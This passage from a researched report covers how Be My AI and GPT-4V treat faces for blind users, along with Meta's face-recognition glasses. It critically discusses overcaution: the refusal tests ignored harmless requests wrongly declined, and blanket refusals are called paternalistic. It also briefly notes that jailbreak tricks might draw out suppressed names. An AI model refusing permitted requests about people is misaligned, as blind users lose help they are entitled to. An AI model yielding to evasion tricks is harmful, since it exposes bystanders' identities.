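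### Why the descriptions came back

Before face descriptions returned, users expected a location check. Mosen had heard that the companies were considering one that would withhold the descriptions in Illinois and allow them elsewhere. On 18 September Lane described a similar plan to isolate the places where the law forbade them, but said that it had to be reliable and could not happen overnight. The descriptions returned the next day. On 1 October Lane told a user whose photos were all failing that this should not happen "even if you are in Illinois". This is weak evidence against a location check, because he was answering a question about a general error and did not say whether face descriptions worked in Illinois.

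On the morning of the return, Lane guessed that Be My Eyes had "a bypass with open AI". Some such arrangement is likely, because OpenAI controlled the model and Bing had its own restrictions. Lane had contacts at the company, and on 14 September he had reported that OpenAI was building safeguards to allow face descriptions within the law. But he began his comment about the bypass with "It looks like", and he gave no details of any agreement between the two companies.

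Redmond also noticed that Be My Eyes issued what he called a "seemingly unrelated" privacy policy update on the morning of 19 September. The tool began describing faces again shortly afterwards, just as he and his colleagues were about to go live with a podcast about the problem. The update may have been related to the change. Be My Eyes had announced a new privacy policy and new terms on 4 September. The terms applied immediately to people who signed up from that day, and to everyone else from 18 September, the day before the tool resumed describing faces.

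A section of the terms on facial images addresses the legal worry, noting that some American states and other jurisdictions may require consent for processing faces with AI. Users who submit a picture of themselves consent to processing that a court might consider "biometric scanning". Users who intentionally submit a picture of other people guarantee that each person has given permission, and users without that permission agree not to upload the picture.

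This may work quite well for a selfie. For the family lunch, it mostly shifts responsibility to the blind man, who now promises that Ruth has agreed. If he never asked her, she could still sue the companies. The word "intentionally" seems to exempt a user who photographs a street sign and catches a passer-by, but then no consent from the passer-by is recorded.

The timing makes the new terms a plausible part of the explanation, but two facts count against this. Be My Eyes had written the terms before the block began, so they were not a response to it. On the day they took full effect, the company was still warning that it might not be able to fully enable face descriptions in the short term, which would be strange if it knew the terms had solved the problem.

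In July 2024 the vice chair of Be My Eyes, Bryan Bashin, said that feedback and data from 19,000 blind testers had "convinced OpenAI" to allow fuller descriptions of faces. This is the company's own account, from an announcement about the value of blind people's data. It helps explain why OpenAI might have wanted to change its mind, but is less helpful in explaining what made the change possible on 19 September. Pressure from testers, an agreement with OpenAI and a new consent clause could all have played a part. At the time, Redmond asked the chief executive, Buckley, who confirmed only that the descriptions were working and referred him back to Monday's statement. OpenAI made a written commitment on the subject on 25 September.

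## Descriptions allowed, names refused

The commitment came in the GPT-4V system card, which OpenAI published as it made image input broadly available. OpenAI wrote that Be My Eyes' testers had repeatedly asked about the faces of people they met, people in social media posts and themselves. A sighted person learns such things by standing in a public place or looking in a mirror. OpenAI was therefore "designing mitigations and processes" that would let the app describe faces and people without naming anyone. It hoped someday to find a way for blind people to identify others too, while addressing concerns about privacy and bias.

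Face descriptions had returned six days earlier, so the word "designing" suggests that the arrangement of 19 September was still provisional.

### What the model refused

OpenAI trained GPT-4V to refuse requests to identify people in photos or to judge whether two photos showed the same person. It also trained the model to refuse requests for sensitive traits, such as age and race, and for ungrounded inferences, which are conclusions about a person that the picture does not support.

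The rule against comparing two photos keeps users from working out a name that the model won't give. Suppose the man at the family lunch has an older picture that he knows shows Ruth. If the model told him that both pictures showed the same woman, he could name her even though the model had never learned her name. A stalker with a picture from a dating site could do the same to a stranger on a train. OpenAI had tested GPT-4V on this task by giving it a reference picture and checking whether it could find the same person among others. But the rule also prevents a blind person sorting old family prints from asking the model which ones show his mother.

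OpenAI tested how well the model recognised gender, race and age, using public collections of face pictures, and found that it did about equally well on all three. It still made the model refuse most requests to identify these traits, reasoning that even a model that was equally accurate for every group could cause harm, depending on how people used it. A more accurate model would therefore not remove the reason for the restriction.

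OpenAI gave the questions "who is more dangerous?" and "what job does she have?" as examples of ungrounded inference. When asked to advise a woman in a picture, an early version of the model produced an answer about body weight and body positivity. To train the model not to give such answers, OpenAI collected examples from red teamers, outside experts who tried to provoke bad behaviour. When a user asked for a person's personality type, for instance, the model was supposed to apologise briefly and decline. OpenAI called this approach conservative and hoped the model could later answer low-risk questions about people.

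The picture does support some guesses about a person's role. In July the tool had said that Riccobono might be a presenter or speaker, because he was standing near a podium with a microphone. A sighted person would have drawn the same conclusion, but a model that refused every question about occupations would leave it out.

The rule on names is much clearer than the rule on everything else. Ruth's short grey hair and round glasses fall into none of the three categories, and OpenAI did not explain how the general model should treat a plain description of them, or whether Be My Eyes could go further and mention that she looked about seventy.

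### What the refusal tests measured

To test the model on identifying people, OpenAI assembled pictures of people with different degrees of fame. It took pictures of celebrities from two public research datasets, CelebA and Celebrity Faces in the Wild, and pictures of politicians from a set showing members of Congress. Pictures of employees represented private and semi-private people. OpenAI reported that it could get the model to refuse more than 98 percent of requests to identify someone and reduce its accuracy to 0 percent.

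The model scored zero because it declined to answer. OpenAI described its accuracy tests as multiple choice with five options, so a model that recognized nobody and guessed at random would be right about 20 percent of the time. The model could presumably still connect Altman's face with his name, but OpenAI had trained it not to. A cleverly worded request might therefore bring the name out. OpenAI tested many known tricks for getting around refusals by putting their text into screenshots, but it did not report separate results for identity questions in that form.

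Because the app handled so many photos, a 98 percent refusal rate could still have let some requests for names through. If 1 percent of September's 25,000 daily descriptions had included such a request, the model would have failed to refuse five of the 250 requests each day. With accuracy at zero, it would probably have answered those five with wrong names, the kind of mistake Agarwal had worried about in July.

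OpenAI reported that the model refused 100 percent of the test requests for ungrounded inferences. OpenAI also wanted the refusals to be concise, but only half of them were, up from 7.5 percent before the extra training.

These are OpenAI's own results on questions and pictures it chose, and it did not say how many pictures it used. More importantly for blind users, the tests counted only refusals of requests the model was supposed to refuse, so a model that declined every question about people would have scored 100 percent on all of them. OpenAI published no figure for how often GPT-4V turned down harmless requests, such as Michael's question about the photo of his wife on the beach. It acknowledged that its refusals about people were "fairly broad but imperfect". It also gave no separate results for Be My AI.

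### The question OpenAI left open

At the end of the card, OpenAI said it wanted to engage the public on whether a model should identify public figures such as Alan Turing from their pictures, and whether it should infer gender, race or emotions. It also asked whether visually impaired people should receive special consideration for the sake of accessibility.

OpenAI had already answered part of the last question by making an exception for Be My Eyes, but it was still unclear how far the exception should go. Turing is a good test case. He died in 1954, so few of the privacy arguments apply to him, and a sighted reader of a history book may recognise him at once. But a model that names him needs some way to determine who counts as a public figure.

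The exception also applies only within an app, so a blind person who opens ChatGPT directly is treated as an ordinary user. A sighted person could get the exception by pretending to be blind. Be My Eyes forbids this in its 2026 terms, but the ban depends largely on people's honesty. A stricter check might require medical proof of blindness, which would be a heavy burden for everyday uses such as having a holiday photo described.

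### The rule in 2026

The current rule is in Be My Eyes' *Using Be My AI*, a help page that was still online in August 2026. Be My AI can describe pictures with faces in them, but it cannot identify the people or give detailed information about them. The company makes an exception for users in Illinois, where it says faces remain blurred and the tool can't describe them.

So the location check that Mosen had heard about in September 2023 did come into use. Be My Eyes says it does not believe its descriptions violate the state's biometric privacy act, but is being cautious there to protect the service for everyone else. It mentions past lawsuits that cost companies hundreds of millions of dollars. The page describes the 2008 act as 15 years old, so the explanation was probably written around 2023. The legal risk has fallen since then, and the company may have changed its practice without updating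 the page.

The Illinois restriction also matches the law poorly. It depends on where the user is, whereas the act protects the person whose face a company scans. The restriction prevents a blind man in Chicago from hearing about his daughter's smile in a photo from Wisconsin, but allows a blind user in Wisconsin to hear about the face of a Chicago woman who has never heard of the app. This is probably the best the company can do, because it can estimate a user's location from an internet address but can't tell from a face where somebody lives.

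Outside Illinois, the conditions are stricter than the help page suggests. The Be My Eyes terms that took effect in February and March 2026 still require the man at the lunch to guarantee that Ruth has agreed. Few people will ask every guest at a wedding for consent, so the terms prohibit much of the ordinary use of a tool that the company offers for describing people.

Ruth has more protection after the upload than she had in 2023. Be My Eyes limits what its AI provider may do with her picture, and also promises in its 2026 privacy policy not to train AI models on it. On its help page, Be My Eyes says it deletes photos after 30 days unless the user chooses to keep them, though that is still a long time to keep a photo uploaded only to have one lunch described.

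Be My AI's users still run into its limits when they ask about people. *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025), a study of how visually impaired people use the tool, recommends that future tools recognise identity more accurately, handle subjective interpretations better and invent fewer details. When the tool fell short, participants relied on their memory of a place, on sounds and on their own judgement, or they asked a person. A blind man at a family lunch can similarly recognise a relative by her voice, but he can't do that with a photo posted online.

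### Be My AI as a mirror

The study's point about subjective interpretations matters most when the face in the photo is the user's own. Milagros Costabel, a journalist who has been blind all her life, wrote about this for the BBC in January 2026, in an article that also ran as The Financial Express' *'AI mirrors' changing the way blind people see themselves* (2026). Each morning she spends 20 minutes applying five skincare products, then takes photos of herself and shares them with the AI in Be My Eyes, as if it were a mirror. The AI helps her tell whether her skin looks the way she wants.

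In the summer of 2023 the app would have blurred those photos, even though, like Kern's selfie, they show no bystanders.

But users now ask for more than description, and apps such as Be My Eyes and Envision can also suggest changes to styling or make-up, according to UNB's *AI-powered apps reshape self-perception for blind users*. Such suggestions require a standard for how a face ought to look, which the model learns from its training pictures. Those pictures often favour a narrow set of Western features and body types, according to TBS Graduates' *Is AI changing how blind people understand beauty and identity?*, an account of Costabel's article. Helena Lewis-Smith, a health psychology researcher at the University of Bristol, says in the TBS Graduates piece that AI lets blind people make the same comparisons that already affect sighted people.

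If Costabel is told that her skin looks uneven, she can't check the mirror and disagree, as a sighted woman could. This makes an unfavourable comparison with an idealised face harder for her to dismiss. According to TBS Graduates, such feedback can increase dissatisfaction and in some cases anxiety or depression. A volunteer's opinion may be just as biased, but the user can hear that it comes from a stranger and can call another volunteer.

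"There is a red patch on your left cheek" reports something visible in the photo. "Your skin could look better" is an ungrounded inference, in OpenAI's terms, because it depends on a standard that the photo does not contain, much like the early model's remarks about a woman's weight. Yet a blanket refusal would be a poor remedy, because Costabel is asking about herself. Refusing to answer in order to protect her self-esteem would be paternalistic in the ordinary sense, which the blurring mostly was not. It seems better for the model to report what is visible first and give an opinion only when she asks for one, making clear that it is an opinion.

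### Seeing AI and enrolled faces

Be My AI describes everyone but does not name them. Microsoft's Seeing AI, by contrast, recognises people whom the user has enrolled. During the dispute, in August 2023, one blind user wrote on AppleVis that, for the time being, they used Seeing AI and two other apps, From Your Eyes and EyeCYou, for facial recognition.

In a typical enrolment system, the user photographs a friend and enters the friend's name. The software then matches faceprints as a face search engine does, but only against the people the user has enrolled. If it finds a match, the phone speaks the name. Otherwise the user learns only that somebody is there.

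With such a system, the man at the lunch could hear that Ruth was sitting at the end of the table if he had enrolled her earlier. She would normally know about it, because she would have stood in front of his camera, and she could have said no. That is better evidence of consent than a guarantee in an app's terms. The system would not identify the stranger on the train or Turing, because it recognizes only the user's own acquaintances.

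Enrolment requires the faceprints that OpenAI wanted to avoid. The software must also scan bystanders' faces to determine that they don't match anyone enrolled. And enrolment is of little use for social media, where many pictures show people the user has never met.

### Meta's glasses

Meta has considered both enrolment and much broader face recognition for its smart glasses, which have a camera and an AI assistant. MacRumors' *Meta Plans 'Name Tag' Facial Recognition for Ray-Ban Smart Glasses* (13 February 2026) summarised a New York Times report that the company might add face recognition that year. Hill, who broke the story about Be My Eyes' blurred faces, was one of the reporters. The feature, known inside Meta as Name Tag, would let wearers identify people and get information about them through the assistant.

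An internal Meta document from May 2025 proposed releasing Name Tag to people at a conference for the blind before releasing it to the general public, according to a passage from the Times report quoted in Pixel Envy's *Meta Plans to Add Facial Recognition to Its Smart Glasses*. Meta did not release it at the conference that year. The document also proposed launching during political turmoil, when the groups likely to attack Meta "would have their resources focused on other concerns".

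Meta had not decided whom the glasses should recognise. The options included people the wearer was already connected to on a Meta platform and strangers with a public account on a site such as Instagram. People familiar with the plans said the glasses would not identify everyone the wearer met, but Pixel Envy pointed out that Instagram has more than three billion monthly users, so a large share of passers-by might be identifiable. By April more than 70 advocacy groups were demanding that Meta drop the feature, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Name Tag* (2026). The groups warned that it would let stalkers, abusers and federal agents silently identify people in public.

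On 4 June WIRED reported finding code for the feature in the phone app that accompanies the glasses. The feature did not appear to be switched on, and Meta said it was still only exploring the technology (Horne, 2026, *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*). *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the code had reached about 50 million phones, and that Meta removed it a day after WIRED's report but denied that the timing was related. The software turned faces from the glasses' camera into biometric signatures and stored the ones it did not recognise on the wearer's device.

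Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, called WIRED's report "incredibly misleading", but in July he confirmed that Meta was considering face identification. He began by discussing blind users. Social Media Today quotes him as saying that they most often ask to know who is in the room, and that they mean people they know, not a global database of faces. In the version he described, the glasses would recognise only people who had introduced themselves to the wearer in person while the glasses were on, or whom the wearer had told the glasses to remember. The data would stay encrypted on the wearer's device.

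This is essentially enrolment, and it would meet a real need. Bosworth has an interest in presenting the feature sympathetically, but the request he reports is believable, and OpenAI had expressed a similar hope in 2023. His account also weakens the case for the broader version, because the glasses can tell blind wearers which of their friends are present without recognising strangers from Instagram.

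OpenAI's feature was an exception for blind people, but Meta's would also serve sighted users. Bosworth said he would use it himself at parties, to remember people he had met before. Most wearers are presumably sighted, since sales of the glasses reached 7 million in 2025, according to *For Meta's Smart Glasses, Access Is An Afterthought* (Aboulafia, 2026). Ariana Aboulafia, who leads a disability rights project at the Center for Democracy & Technology, accused Meta of using accessibility as a "Trojan horse" for a tool that threatens everyone's privacy. Aboulafia also cited the American Foundation for the Blind's view that the glasses help with accessibility "only by coincidence".

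Aboulafia acknowledges that some blind people find the glasses useful, and Be My Eyes is expanding its partnership with Meta, according to Double Tap's *Be My Eyes Surpasses 1 Million Users and Launches Foundation*. But blind people are also bystanders, and they cannot see the small, dim light that shows when the glasses are recording.
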